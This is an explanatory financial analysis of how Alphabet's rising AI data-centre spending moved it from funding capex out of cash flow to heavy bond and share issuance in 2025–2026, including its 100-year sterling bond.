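# Alphabet's shift from cash-funded to debt-funded AI spending

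## How Alphabet paid for its growth until early 2026

Alphabet Inc. is the American holding company that owns Google and smaller businesses such as the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Its revenue in 2025 was $402.8 billion, nearly three quarters of it from advertising. For years, advertising produced enough cash for Alphabet to pay for its data centres, spend most of what remained on share buybacks, and borrow very little. AI has made this harder to sustain. Alphabet's yearly spending on long-lived assets, mainly servers and data centres, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, and in February 2026 the company said this spending would roughly double within the year. Later that month it sold almost $32 billion of bonds, including one due in 100 years.

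Those bonds made the change visible, but Alphabet had already started borrowing on a new scale in May 2025. By the end of that year, its long-term debt had more than quadrupled.

### Cash flow and bonds

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it will use for years. Alphabet spends almost all of its capex on computing. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi put the 2025 split at about 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking equipment.

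Operating cash flow is the cash that comes in from running the business, before capex. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2026), the filing that carried its results for 2025, defines free cash flow as operating cash flow minus capex. A company can give free cash flow to shareholders, spend it on acquisitions, use it to pay down debt or keep it. Profit is a poor guide to free cash flow. Alphabet's net income in 2025 was $132.2 billion, partly because of $24.1 billion of pre-tax gains, mostly unrealised, on its stakes in other companies. Also, a server that Alphabet pays for today reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation, which spreads the cost over the server's expected useful life.

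Net cash is a company's cash and marketable securities (investments it can sell quickly) minus its debt. If the debt is larger, the company has net debt.

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. If a company sells a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon, or fixed yearly interest, of 5%, the buyer pays $1,000, receives $50 a year, and gets the $1,000 back after ten years, at maturity. The bond's price can change in the meantime. If interest rates rise soon after the sale and the buyer wants to sell, the next investor may pay only about $926, which raises the yearly return, or yield, to 6%. Lenders also compare the yield with that of a government bond of similar maturity. If the government was paying 4.4% when the company sold its bond at 5%, the difference, called the spread, was 0.6 of a percentage point, or 60 basis points. The spread is roughly the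 extra return investors require for lending to the company instead of the government.

Companies usually sell several bonds at once, each with its own maturity and coupon, and bankers call each one a tranche. Alphabet's bonds are senior unsecured notes, backed by the company's general promise to pay and not by specific assets such as buildings or machines.

### Where the cash went

Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives three years of cash flows. The free cash flow and net borrowing lines below are calculated from its figures by subtraction.

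| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 101.7 | 125.3 | 164.7 |
| Capital expenditure | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| Free cash flow | 69.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| Share buybacks | 61.5 | 62.2 | 45.7 |
| Dividends | 0 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Net payments on staff share awards | 9.8 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| Debt raised minus debt repaid | −0.8 | 0.9 | 32.1 |

The first two columns show Alphabet's old model, in which it paid for all of its capex with cash from operations and then spent more than 85% of its free cash flow on buybacks. In a buyback, a company purchases and cancels its own shares, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. Alphabet did not pay a dividend until June 2024. That year, buybacks, dividends and payments on staff share awards (largely tax due when the shares vest) came to $81.8 billion, about $9 billion more than free cash flow.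 Alphabet covered the gap with savings and very little borrowing, taking $16.7 billion more out of marketable securities than it put in.

Free cash flow then stayed almost level in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, annual operating cash flow grew by $63 billion and annual capex by $59 billion, so nearly all of the extra cash went into data centres and their equipment. Free cash flow also varied within 2025, dropping to $5.3 billion in the second quarter, when operating cash flow dipped and capex rose, and recovering to about $24.5 billion in each of the next two quarters.

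Alphabet cut share buybacks first, from $15.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $5.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025. At the end of 2025 it still had board authorization to buy another $69.5 billion of shares, so the board's limit did not force the cut.

### From cheap debt to large debt

Alphabet made its largest bond sale before 2025 in August 2020, though it did not need the money. It already held $121 billion of cash and investments, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet raises $10B with the biggest, cheapest bond sale in its history* (2020). But it could borrow very cheaply. Duguid (2020) reported in *Google owner Alphabet issues record $10 billion bond at lowest-ever price* that investors placed more than $31 billion of orders for $10 billion of bonds, at a time when interest rates were low and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was buying corporate debt. The five-year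 bonds had a coupon of 0.45%. One fund manager told Duguid that this was about twice the yield on a five-year US government bond, which implies a spread of just over 0.2 percentage points.

*Alphabet in Inaugural $5.75 Billion Sustainability Bonds Issuance* (2020), from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that acted for Alphabet, lists all six tranches of the bond sale. Their maturities ranged from five to 40 years, and even the 40-year notes had a coupon of only 2.25%. Alphabet set aside $5.75 billion of the proceeds for environmental and social projects. The rest was for general corporate purposes, including acquisitions.

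Alphabet's borrowing changed little for more than four years after that. At the end of 2024 it had $10.9 billion of long-term debt, most of it left over from 2020, and $2.3 billion of commercial paper, which is borrowing for periods of months or less. Its outstanding notes had a face value of $12.0 billion but a market value of about $9.0 billion. Nobody seriously doubted that Alphabet would repay, but interest rates had risen, so notes paying around 2% were unattractive at full price, as with the $926 bond.

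Alphabet returned to the bond market in May 2025 and again in November, selling dollar and euro notes each time. The table's 2020 averages are weighted by tranche size, and the 2025 averages are those Alphabet published.

| Sale | Amount | Average coupon | Average maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | $10.0 billion | 1.57% | 21 years |
| May 2025, dollars | $5.0 billion | 4.89% | 24 years |
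| May 2025, euros | €6.75 billion | 3.31% | 14 years |
| November 2025, dollars | $17.0 billion | 4.92% | 20 years |
| November 2025, euros | €6.5 billion | 3.44% | 16 years |

In November, Alphabet also sold $500 million of three-year notes with an interest rate that resets every quarter. Its 2025 notes raised $37.3 billion after costs, two thirds of it in November. The company repaid $1 billion that year, the five-year tranche from 2020. Long-term debt was $46.5 billion on 31 December 2025.

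Alphabet's dollar bond sales of August 2020 and November 2025 are comparable because their average maturities are nearly the same. Each $10 billion borrowed costs Alphabet about $157 million a year in interest on the 2020 bonds and about $492 million on the 2025 bonds. Most of that increase probably reflects the general rise in interest rates rather than new doubt about Alphabet. Still, the simplest explanation that could be given for the 2020 borrowing, that money was almost free, does not apply to the 2025 debt.

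Alphabet's operations generated enough cash in 2025 to cover its capex and nearly all its other spending. Free cash flow, which is what remains after capex, covered the buybacks, the dividends and the payments on staff share awards, with about $3 billion to spare. Other outlays, such as small acquisitions and stakes in private companies, would have left Alphabet less than $5 billion short for the year if it had borrowed nothing. It raised $32.1 billion more debt than it repaid, and its cash and marketable securities rose by $31.2 billion, to $126.8 billion. Nobody can trace a particular dollar, but it looks much more likely that Alphabet was building reserves for large future spending than that it could not pay its current bills.

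For the same reason, net cash hardly changed. It was about $81.5 billion at the end of 2024 and $78.3 billion at the end of 2025, counting notes due within a year and commercial paper as debt. Interest was not yet a burden either, as Alphabet's interest expense for the year was $736 million and it earned $4.3 billion in interest on its holdings. However, $36.1 billion of the debt's $49.1 billion face value falls due after 2030, and the last of the notes sold in 2025 matures in 2075.

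Alphabet's description of its funding changed along with the figures. Each annual report lists long-term trends that the company expects to affect its results. In the list for 2024, Alphabet wrote that it would invest heavily but did not mention outside funding. A year later, it added an item on external financing and warned that it might continue to seek "debt or other forms of financing" for its capital and operating needs. It also raised the limit on its commercial paper programme from $10 billion to $25 billion, although it had no commercial paper outstanding at the end of 2025.

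### The guidance of 4 February 2026

In July 2025 Alphabet raised its forecast for that year's capital expenditure to about $85 billion (Alphabet, 2025), but it ended up spending $91.4 billion. In October it told investors to expect a "significant increase" in 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Analysts' average forecasts for 2026 were about $115 billion in one survey and just under $120 billion in another, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). On 4 February 2026 Alphabet announced a much higher range of $175 billion to $185 billion.

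Ashkenazi told investors that the money was for computing capacity to develop AI models at Google DeepMind, improve Google's consumer services and advertising, and meet demand from cloud customers. She expected just over half of the company's machine-learning capacity in 2026 to go to the cloud business. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added that capacity takes a long time to arrive, so what Alphabet could offer in 2026 depended largely on its spending in earlier years. He expected supply to remain short throughout the year despite the new budget.

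Alphabet's capex range of $175 billion to $185 billion exceeds its 2025 operating cash flow of $164.7 billion by about $10 billion to $20 billion, before buybacks and dividends.

That comparison is too pessimistic because operating cash flow was growing quickly, by 23% in 2024 and 31% in 2025. Another year of growth at the 2025 rate would raise it to about $216.5 billion and leave free cash flow of roughly $31.5 billion to $41.5 billion. But 31% may be too high an assumption. A US tax law of July 2025 let companies deduct research costs and some capital spending sooner, which helped that year's cash flow. Alphabet also ended 2025 with $15.6 billion of fines and legal settlements that it had booked but not yet paid, and any of that it pays in 2026 will reduce operating cash flow.

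Even the generous figure falls well short of what Alphabet had been doing with its money. Buybacks and dividends took $55.8 billion in 2025. The company had also agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security firm, for $32.0 billion in cash, and Intersect, which builds data centres and power supplies for them, for $4.8 billion in cash plus its debts, and it expected to complete both purchases in 2026. Together these come to $92.6 billion, or $51 billion to $61 billion more than free cash flow would cover. Holding buybacks to the pace of late 2025 would narrow the gap to something like $27 billion to $37 billion. (Alphabet also put up most of a $16 billion investment round for Waymo in February. That belongs in a separate column, since Alphabet's accounts include Waymo's and the cash leaves the group only as Waymo spends it.)

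So Alphabet could cut what it paid to shareholders, draw on its $126.8 billion of savings, or raise money from outside. On the February call, Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked Ashkenazi whether the company had a target for operating income or free cash flow when it set its investment budget. She didn't name one, but said Alphabet estimates what each investment might yield in the short and long term, and also considers its cash flow and balance sheet to keep "a very healthy financial position for the organization".

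## The February 2026 bond sales and the 100-year bond

On Monday 9 February 2026, five days after that call, Alphabet sold $20 billion of notes in dollars. The next day it sold £5.5 billion of bonds in sterling and 3.055 billion in Swiss francs, its first in either currency. The three sales raised $31.51 billion in total, according to The Financial Express' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (2026), a Reuters report. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026) noted that they took less than 24 hours.

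### Two days of selling

A company usually sets the interest rate on a large bond after its banks have gauged demand. The banks first circulate "price talk", a suggested spread over government bond yields. Fund managers and insurers reply with the amounts they would buy, and if demand is strong, the banks can cut the spread, sell more bonds, or both.

Investors had expected Alphabet to sell about $15 billion of bonds on the Monday, but orders passed $100 billion and Alphabet sold $20 billion, according to a Bloomberg article in Treasury & Risk. The banks first offered the longest dollar notes, due in 2066, at about 1.2 percentage points above US Treasuries, then cut the spread to 0.95. That quarter of a point saves Alphabet about $4.4 million a year on $1.75 billion of notes, or $175 million over their 40 years. The final spread on the three-year notes was only 0.27 of a point, according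 to Gizmodo's *Pensions Bet That Google Will Still Be Raking in Cash*.

Five dollars of orders for every dollar of bonds was normal for these companies. Alphabet's $17.5 billion sale of dollar bonds in November 2025 drew about $90 billion of orders. The week before Alphabet's February 2026 sale, the software and cloud company Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds and received $129 billion of orders at the peak, a little over five to one, although investors worried more about Oracle's prospects. Investors also often ask for more bonds than they want because they expect the banks to give them only part of their order. Spreads are better evidence of demand because they show what lenders finally accepted. Alphabet "paid very, very skinny spreads", the bond-market editor John Atkins said in Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree*.

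Narrow spreads give lenders a reason to hesitate. A $1 million investment in the three-year notes would earn about $2,700 a year more than lending the same amount to the US government. Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025. Its head of US credit strategy, Vishwas Patkar, thought so many new bonds would widen spreads, which would lower the price of the bonds investors already held. Some investors, including the fund manager Impax, did not buy.

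The sterling sale drew just under £30 billion of orders on the Tuesday, the most for any sterling bond sale except the British government's own, according to GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026). The previous record for the size of a single corporate sale in sterling was £3 billion, set by the electricity company National Grid in 2016, according to City AM's *Will Alphabet’s century bond start a new trend*. The century bond, a £1 billion note that Alphabet must repay in 2126, drew nearly £10 billion of the orders, almost ten times the amount on sale. Orders for the rest of the sterling notes were a little over four times the amount on sale.

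The amounts and coupons below come from *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) and *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026), both by Alphabet's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb.

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.5 billion | 3.700% | $92.5 million |
| 2031 | $3.0 billion | 4.100% | $123.0 million |
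| 2033 | $3.0 billion | 4.400% | $132.0 million |
| 2036 | $4.25 billion | 4.800% | $204.0 million |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 5.500% | $82.5 million |
| 2056 | $4.0 billion | 5.650% | $226.0 million |
| 2066 | $1.75 billion | 5.750% | $100.6 million |
| **All dollar notes** | **$20.0 billion** | **4.80% (average)** | **$960.6 million** |
| 2029 | £750 million | 4.125% | £30.9 million |
| 2032 | £1.25 billion | 4.625% | £57.8 million |
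| 2041 | £1.25 billion | 5.500% | £68.8 million |
| 2058 | £1.25 billion | 5.875% | £73.4 million |
| 2126 | £1.0 billion | 6.125% | £61.3 million |
| **All sterling notes** | **£5.5 billion** | **5.31% (average)** | **£292.2 million** |
| 2029 | CHF 905 million | 0.4270% | CHF 3.9 million |
| 2032 | CHF 700 million | 0.8900% | CHF 6.2 million |
| 2036 | CHF 575 million | 1.2525% | CHF 7.2 million |
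| 2041 | CHF 455 million | 1.5823% | CHF 7.2 million |
| 2051 | CHF 420 million | 1.8675% | CHF 7.8 million |
| **All franc notes** | **CHF 3.055 billion** | **1.06% (average)** | **CHF 32.3 million** |

The yearly interest on all 17 tranches comes to about $1.4 billion at that week's exchange rates. That is nearly twice Alphabet's interest expense in 2025, but less than 1% of that year's operating cash flow.

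### Why the franc notes are not simply cheaper

Alphabet pays much less interest on the franc notes than on the dollar notes, which average 4.80%. Maturity explains only a small part of the gap. Alphabet borrowed for about ten years on average in francs and 15 in dollars, but even on notes due in the same year, 2036, it pays 1.2525% in francs and 4.80% in dollars.

Alphabet has to repay the loan in francs. If it converts the borrowed francs into dollars to buy servers in the United States and the franc then rises against the dollar, every interest payment and the final repayment will cost more dollars. A rise of 3.5% a year, or 41% over ten years, would bring the cost of the loan to 4.8% a year in dollars, the same as the dollar notes. The franc loan is cheaper than the dollar notes only if the franc rises by less than 3.5% a year.

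Alphabet could remove this risk by agreeing now on a price for the francs it will need later, but that price already reflects the gap between dollar and franc interest rates. For example, if Alphabet borrows 1,000 francs for a year at 1%, when a franc costs $1.30 and dollar loans cost 4.5%, it receives $1,300 and will owe 1,010 francs. A bank that promises to deliver those francs in a year can borrow dollars at 4.5%, buy francs today and earn 1% on them until delivery, so it will charge about $1.345 per franc. Alphabet would then pay about $1,358, the same as if it had borrowed $1,300 at 4.5%. If the bank charged much less, traders could make a riskless profit by borrowing in one currency and lending in the other until the price rose.

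Alphabet can still save a little if Swiss investors accept a smaller spread than American investors do, because the bank's price depends on general interest rates in the two countries, not on Alphabet's own spread. The saving is probably tenths of a percentage point, far less than three and a half points. Access to other lenders is a more certain benefit. Alphabet had just borrowed $20 billion from dollar investors and didn't have to ask them for another $11.5 billion the next day.

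Alphabet also doesn't need to convert all of the borrowed sterling into dollars. It can spend some of it in the UK, where, according to City AM, it has pledged to invest £5 billion and recently put £775 million into its data-centre subsidiary. It can also pay interest out of its British revenue. City AM also suggests that the pound's strength in February could reduce the cost of the loan in later years. That saving depends on the pound falling, so that Alphabet needs fewer dollars to pay its lenders. If the pound rises, the loan will cost more.

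### The arithmetic of the century bond

Alphabet pays £61.25 million a year in interest on the 100-year bond, or £6.125 billion over its full term. In 2126 it must also repay the £1 billion it borrowed.

News reports put the bond's yield at about 6.05%, slightly below the 6.125% coupon. That would mean buyers paid more than face value, about 101.2 pence per pound of debt. But the Chinese news site TMTPost reported in *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔* that Alphabet had sold the bond slightly below face value.

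Both reports can be right. British government bonds, known as gilts, pay interest twice a year, and traders often quote other sterling yields on the same half-yearly basis to make them comparable. Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the document for prospective buyers, states that the company's sterling notes pay interest only once a year. A yield quoted as 6.05% on a half-yearly basis means 3.025% every six months, which compounds to 6.14% a year (1.03025 × 1.03025 = 1.0614). At 6.14%, the bond is worth about 99.7 pence in the pound, which fits TMTPost's report. This explanation is a reconstruction, but no other simple one reconciles the two reports, and it makes 6.14% the better figure for calculations.

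The price of any such bond is the value today of all its future payments. With a yearly interest payment *C*, a final repayment *F*, a yield *y* and *n* years to run:

price = (*C* / *y*) × (1 − (1 + *y*)^−*n*) + *F* × (1 + *y*)^−*n*

At 6.14% a year, a pound due in one year is worth 94 pence today, and a pound due in 100 years is worth about a quarter of a penny. The £1 billion that Alphabet must repay in 2126 is therefore worth about £2.6 million now (£2.8 million using 6.05% as a plain yearly rate). Buyers paid roughly £997 million, almost entirely for the interest. Everything Alphabet owes after 2076, including the repayment, accounts for only about £51 million of that price.

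For this reason, the price depends surprisingly little on whether Google will still exist in 2126, the question most headlines asked. GlobalCapital pointed out that Google is only 27 years old and that, by the accounting firm EY's estimate, the average company lasts 15 years in the S&P 500 share index. But companies also leave the index when a rival buys them or when they shrink, and neither means that they stop paying their debts. The worst case for lenders is that Alphabet one day stops paying and they recover nothing.

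| Alphabet pays interest for | Yearly return to a buyer at issue |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.0% |
| 30 years | 4.5% |
| 50 years | 5.8% |
| 100 years, then repays | 6.14% |

If Alphabet collapsed after 50 years, the original buyers would lose about a third of a percentage point of annual return. A collapse after 20 years would be a very bad result, since they could have earned more from gilts. Alphabet's prospects in the 2040s therefore matter much more to buyers than its prospects in the 2120s.

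Alphabet paid the buyers something for that risk. Gizmodo reported a spread of about 1.2 percentage points over a 100-year British government bond. No such bond exists, and the longest British government bonds mature in the 2070s, so the comparison must be with a shorter one. Gizmodo also wrote that Alphabet was arguably getting better rates on the century bond than on its shorter debt. That seems wrong, because 1.2 points is the widest of the three spreads reported for the sale, compared with 0.95 for the 40-year dollar notes and 0.27 for the three-year ones.

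### Who wants a 100-year bond

Rising interest rates are a more immediate danger to holders than default. The next table shows how much each bond's price would fall if its yield rose by one percentage point. It includes, for comparison, the 100-year bond that Austria sold in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%.

| Bond | Price change if its yield rises by one point |
|---|---|
| Alphabet sterling note due 2029 | −2.7% |
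| Alphabet sterling note due 2058 | −12.8% |
| Alphabet sterling note due 2126 | −14.0% |
| Austrian bond due 2117, at its 2017 yield | −31% |

The extra 68 years between Alphabet's two longest sterling notes add little interest-rate risk, because payments so far off are worth little today. The size of the coupon matters more. Austria's buyers accepted about 2.1% a year, so most of their bond's value came from distant payments, which are the most sensitive to changes in interest rates. In February 2026 the bond traded at 58.6% of face value, GlobalCapital reported. The University of Oxford's century bond, issued the same year as Austria's, had lost more than two thirds of its price in five years, according to City AM. GlobalCapital warned that Alphabet's buyers could suffer similarly. They could lose money, but yields would have to rise far more than they did for Austria's lenders to cause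 losses as large.

Some buyers want this sensitivity to interest rates. Company pension funds and life insurers that have promised people lifetime pensions owe payments for decades. When interest rates fall, they need more money today to be sure of meeting those payments. A one-point fall in yields would also raise the price of Alphabet's century bond by about 19%, so their assets would grow along with their obligations. The bond is less unusual in this respect than its 100-year term suggests, because the average payment, weighted by its value today, arrives after about 17 years. An analyst quoted in City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* said insurers and pension funds are the typical buyers of such debt, and Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that they were the main buyers of this bond.

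Investors who wanted long-dated sterling debt had few alternatives. GlobalCapital described a shortage of long-dated company bonds in sterling, and the British government was also selling fewer long bonds. Portfolio Adviser reported that the UK's Debt Management Office planned to cut long-dated gilts to 9.5% of its sales, from an average of 20%.

Other funds bought to stay close to their rivals. Many measure themselves against an index of all sterling corporate bonds, and £5.5 billion of new Alphabet debt immediately became a noticeable part of that index. A City trader told City AM that a fund without any of it would be "underweight Alphabet exposure, underweight everything relative to everyone else". Buying for this reason reveals little about a fund's opinion of Alphabet. Some buyers also plan to sell early. When Austria sold its bond, a senior banker accused investors of "taking short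 term performance over long term prudence", because they hoped the price would rise quickly and they could sell before any trouble.

Alphabet's 100-year bond had lost more than 7% of its value by 22 July, Lyon (2026) reported in *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure*. A day later dealers were bidding 89.978 pence in the pound, the first time the price had fallen below 90, according to TMTPost. Lyon attributed the loss to investors' growing doubts about the hyperscalers and to the war in Iran, which began in late February and raised expectations of inflation, especially in Britain, which imports energy.

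A price of 89.978 pence implies a yield of about 6.7% on a half-yearly basis, 0.65 percentage points more than in February. TMTPost reported that the spread had reached 1.398 points at its widest, up from about 1.2. If both reports measured the spread comparably, doubts about Alphabet and its peers explain at most 0.2 points, less than a third of the rise. The rest came from higher government yields, which would have hurt holders of almost any long sterling bond.

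None of this costs Alphabet anything. It still pays £61.25 million a year, and it would have had to offer roughly £7 million a year more to borrow the same way in late July.

### What the lenders did without

A bond contract often includes covenants, promises that limit what the borrower can do while it owes the money. Alphabet's contract has very few. In its prospectus supplement the company warned that nothing in the terms would:

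- require it to keep any minimum level of income, cash flow or net worth, or any financial ratio;
- limit how much more it can borrow, including debt that ranks ahead of these notes because it is secured on particular assets;
- stop its subsidiaries from borrowing;
- restrict dividends, share buybacks or investments;
- oblige it to buy the notes back if someone else takes control of the company.

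Strong companies seldom accept the first four limits, so their absence is not remarkable. But most highly rated borrowers do accept the fifth, a promise to repay bondholders after a change in control, typically if the new owner also adds so much debt that the company's credit rating collapses. Anthony Canales, head of global research at the firm Covenant Review, told Reuters that he would expect this clause in most such bonds, and that Oracle's February notes and Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025 lacked it too. He said this was because investors see little risk of needing it with companies this large. Julia Khandoshko, who runs the broker Mind Money, worried that other borrowers would now try for the same terms.

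Canales's explanation is convincing for the notes due in 2029, because hardly anyone could afford to buy Alphabet and the lenders will be repaid in three years. The explanation is weaker for a lender who may hold the debt for 30 years, because a company's size today is poor evidence of who will own it in the 2050s. The century bond has the same terms as the three-year note, although its holders depend on those terms for 97 years longer.

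Bondholders are also exposed because the notes are debts of Alphabet Inc., the parent company, while its subsidiaries run most of the business and do not guarantee the notes. If a subsidiary such as Google failed, its own creditors would have first claim on its assets, and Alphabet's bondholders could reach only what was left. At the end of 2025 this risk was mostly theoretical because the subsidiaries had no long-term debt and about $2.5 billion of finance leases, excluding data centre leases that had not yet begun. But the notes do not limit how much the subsidiaries may borrow later.

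Under the form of the three-year sterling note that Alphabet filed on 13 February, its obligation to pay is "absolute and unconditional". The company cannot reduce the interest, cut the principal or postpone repayment without the consent of every holder affected, though a majority of holders can agree to change most other terms. If Alphabet defaults, holders can demand immediate repayment in full.

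Holders are also protected against unwelcome early repayment. Alphabet may redeem its sterling notes at any time, but until a set date (a month before maturity for the three-year note) it must pay at least the present value of all remaining payments, discounted at slightly more than the yield on a gilt. Gilts yield less than Alphabet's notes, so early redemption is expensive. Cancelling the £1 billion century bond on the day of the sale would have cost roughly £1.2 billion. Alphabet therefore cannot cheaply refinance the bond if interest rates fall.

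Under a clause that is especially relevant to the 100-year bond, Alphabet will pay in dollars if it cannot obtain sterling for reasons beyond its control, or if public institutions in the international banking community no longer settle transactions in sterling. Paying in dollars under these conditions will not count as a default.

### Motorola's lenders and other precedents

Century bonds are rare, but less rare than the reaction in February suggested. Borrowers have sold about 360 bonds with maturities of 100 years or more in the past four decades, including a record of about 40 in 1997, City AM reported, citing S&P data. American issuers at that time included Ford, Coca-Cola, Disney and IBM. The only sterling issuers Lyon counted before Alphabet were Oxford, the medical charity the Wellcome Trust and the French energy company EDF.

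Century bonds are hard to use as a forecast, although some commentators treat them as a sign that a boom is about to end. The idea has some logic, since lenders agree to such terms only when they are confident or short of better options. GlobalCapital gave the example of Rabobank, a Dutch bank that sold a century bond in 2010 while it had the highest possible credit rating and lost that rating from S&P the next year. But such sales happen nine times a year on average, so one will often come shortly before bad news by chance. After the record year of 1997, American technology shares kept rising until March 2000.

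The most discussed precedent was Motorola, then a leading mobile phone maker, which borrowed $300 million for 100 years in 1997. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Plans Tech's First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026) described it as the last technology company to sell such a bond before Alphabet. City AM suggested Rockwell, an industrial automation company that borrowed $200 million in 1998, due in 2098. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis, cited Motorola as a warning. According to Gizmodo's summary of his post, Motorola was among the 25 most profitable companies in America when it sold the bond, and Nokia overtook it in mobile phones the next year. Motorola now ranks well outside the top 300 companies by market value.

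Burry was right about the business. Motorola split in two in 2011. Google bought the half that made phones, then sold it to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2014. The other half, Motorola Solutions, makes radios and other equipment for police and emergency services, and it still owes money on the century bond.

The lenders did much better than the comparison suggests. By February 2026, Motorola had kept up its interest payments for 28 years. Gizmodo reported that the bond trades at about 80% of its face value, a discount that can be explained by its low coupon of 5.22% rather than by Motorola's decline. When Motorola sold the bond, 30-year US government bonds yielded more than 6%, so buyers must have paid well under face value. At a yield of 7%, for example, the price would have been about 75%. At today's price of 80%, a new buyer earns about 6.5% a year, which is an ordinary return for very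 long company debt in 2026 and doesn't suggest that investors expect a default.

Motorola's story is therefore a better warning for Alphabet's shareholders than for its bondholders. Shareholders who pay a high price for a dominant company need it to stay dominant, while bondholders only need it to remain able to pay its debts. The American retailer J.C. Penney is a more worrying precedent for lenders. It also sold a 100-year bond in 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2020, when the bond had 77 years left.

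## What the new money did to the balance sheet and cash flow

February's bonds lifted Alphabet's long-term debt from $46.5 billion at the end of December 2025 to $77.5 billion at the end of March 2026. Further borrowing took it to $98.2 billion in June and about $125 billion in September. Over the same nine months, Alphabet's capital expenditure overtook the cash from its operations, and the company raised about $62 billion by selling new shares.

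### Debt after February

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report to the US securities regulator, lists the company's debt by year of issue and currency. The table shows face values and converts foreign-currency notes into dollars at June's exchange rates.

| Change in debt, January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Face value on 31 December 2025 | 49.1 |
| February notes in dollars, sterling and francs | +31.0 |
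| Second-quarter euro notes (€9.0 billion, average coupon 3.90%) | +10.2 |
| Second-quarter Canadian dollar notes (C$8.5 billion, 4.35%) | +6.0 |
| Second-quarter yen notes (¥576.5 billion, 2.65%) | +3.6 |
| Other long-term debt | +1.7 |
| Exchange-rate change on the 2025 euro notes | −0.5 |
| Face value on 30 June 2026 | 101.1 |

February's borrowing therefore accounts for about 60% of the half-year's increase in long-term debt. It also accounts for nearly all of the first quarter's increase, which was $31.0 billion according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for that quarter.

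Alphabet sold another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Adding them to June's long-term debt gives about $127 billion. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported that the debt grew about 479% over the year to September, to 5.8 times its earlier level. Subtracting the November 2025 notes from December's figure leaves roughly $21.5 billion for September 2025, and 5.8 times that is about $125 billion. The two estimates are close enough, given that exchange rates also moved. February's share of the year's increase had therefore fallen to about 40% by September. On 2 November Alphabet was raising another €6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet taps European debt markets for a €6 billion bond sale* (2026), which relied on a post on X.

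Foreign-currency notes also rose from 32% of Alphabet's debt in December to 45% in June. Alphabet's foreign businesses reduce the exchange-rate risk on these notes. If the euro rises, its euro debt costs more in dollars, but its European subsidiaries also become worth more, which offsets the increase. As of June, Alphabet had formally designated $23.8 billion of its foreign-currency debt, about half, as a hedge of this kind.

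### Where the money came from and where it went

The two lists below rearrange Alphabet's cash flow statement to show where its money came from and what the company did with it. Figures are in billions of dollars and cover January to June 2026. The two totals are equal because any money the company did not spend counts as an addition to cash.

| Sources | Amount | Uses | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
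| Operations | 84.9 | Capital expenditure | 80.6 |
| Debt raised minus debt repaid | 51.0 | Acquisitions and intangible assets | 33.7 |
| Common stock | 30.5 | Non-marketable securities, net of sales | 20.4 |
| Preferred stock | 19.1 | Net payments on staff share awards | 12.1 |
| Stakes in subsidiaries sold to outsiders | 3.8 | Marketable securities, net of sales | 9.8 |
| | | Dividends | 5.2 |
| | | Other, including exchange rates | 2.2 |
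| | | Added to cash | 25.2 |
| **Total** (rounded) | **189.2** | **Total** | **189.2** |

Non-marketable securities are mostly stakes in private companies, which have no public share price. Preferred stock pays a set dividend and ranks ahead of common stock; Alphabet's will later convert into common stock.

Cash from operations still covered capex in that half-year, but with only $4.3 billion left over. Alphabet raised $104.3 billion from outside, which paid for nearly everything else on the right-hand side. Lenders provided $51.0 billion of that and buyers of Alphabet's own shares provided $49.6 billion, so "debt-funded" describes only about half of the outside money.

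Capital expenditure rose from 62% of Alphabet's operating cash flow in the first half of 2025 to 95% in the first half of 2026. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 but bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026.

Alphabet spent nearly all of the two quarters' $33.7 billion in acquisitions between January and March, and most of that must have been the $32.0 billion for Wiz, the cloud security company. It raised $29.9 billion of debt that quarter, after repayments, and its cash and marketable securities ended March within $3 million of their level at the end of December. From that quarter alone, a reader might reasonably conclude that the new debt, including the 100-year bond, had funded the Wiz purchase.

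In the second quarter, Alphabet invested $21.1 billion in private companies and raised $49.6 billion from the new shares. Capital expenditures of $44.9 billion exceeded operating cash flow of $39.1 billion for the first time that year.

### What "debt-funded" can mean

No record links the February bonds to particular data centres. Alphabet sold its 2026 notes for "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that does not commit it to any specific use, and the proceeds go into the same accounts as advertising revenue. Any statement about what the debt paid for therefore depends on how the reader matches spending to sources of cash.

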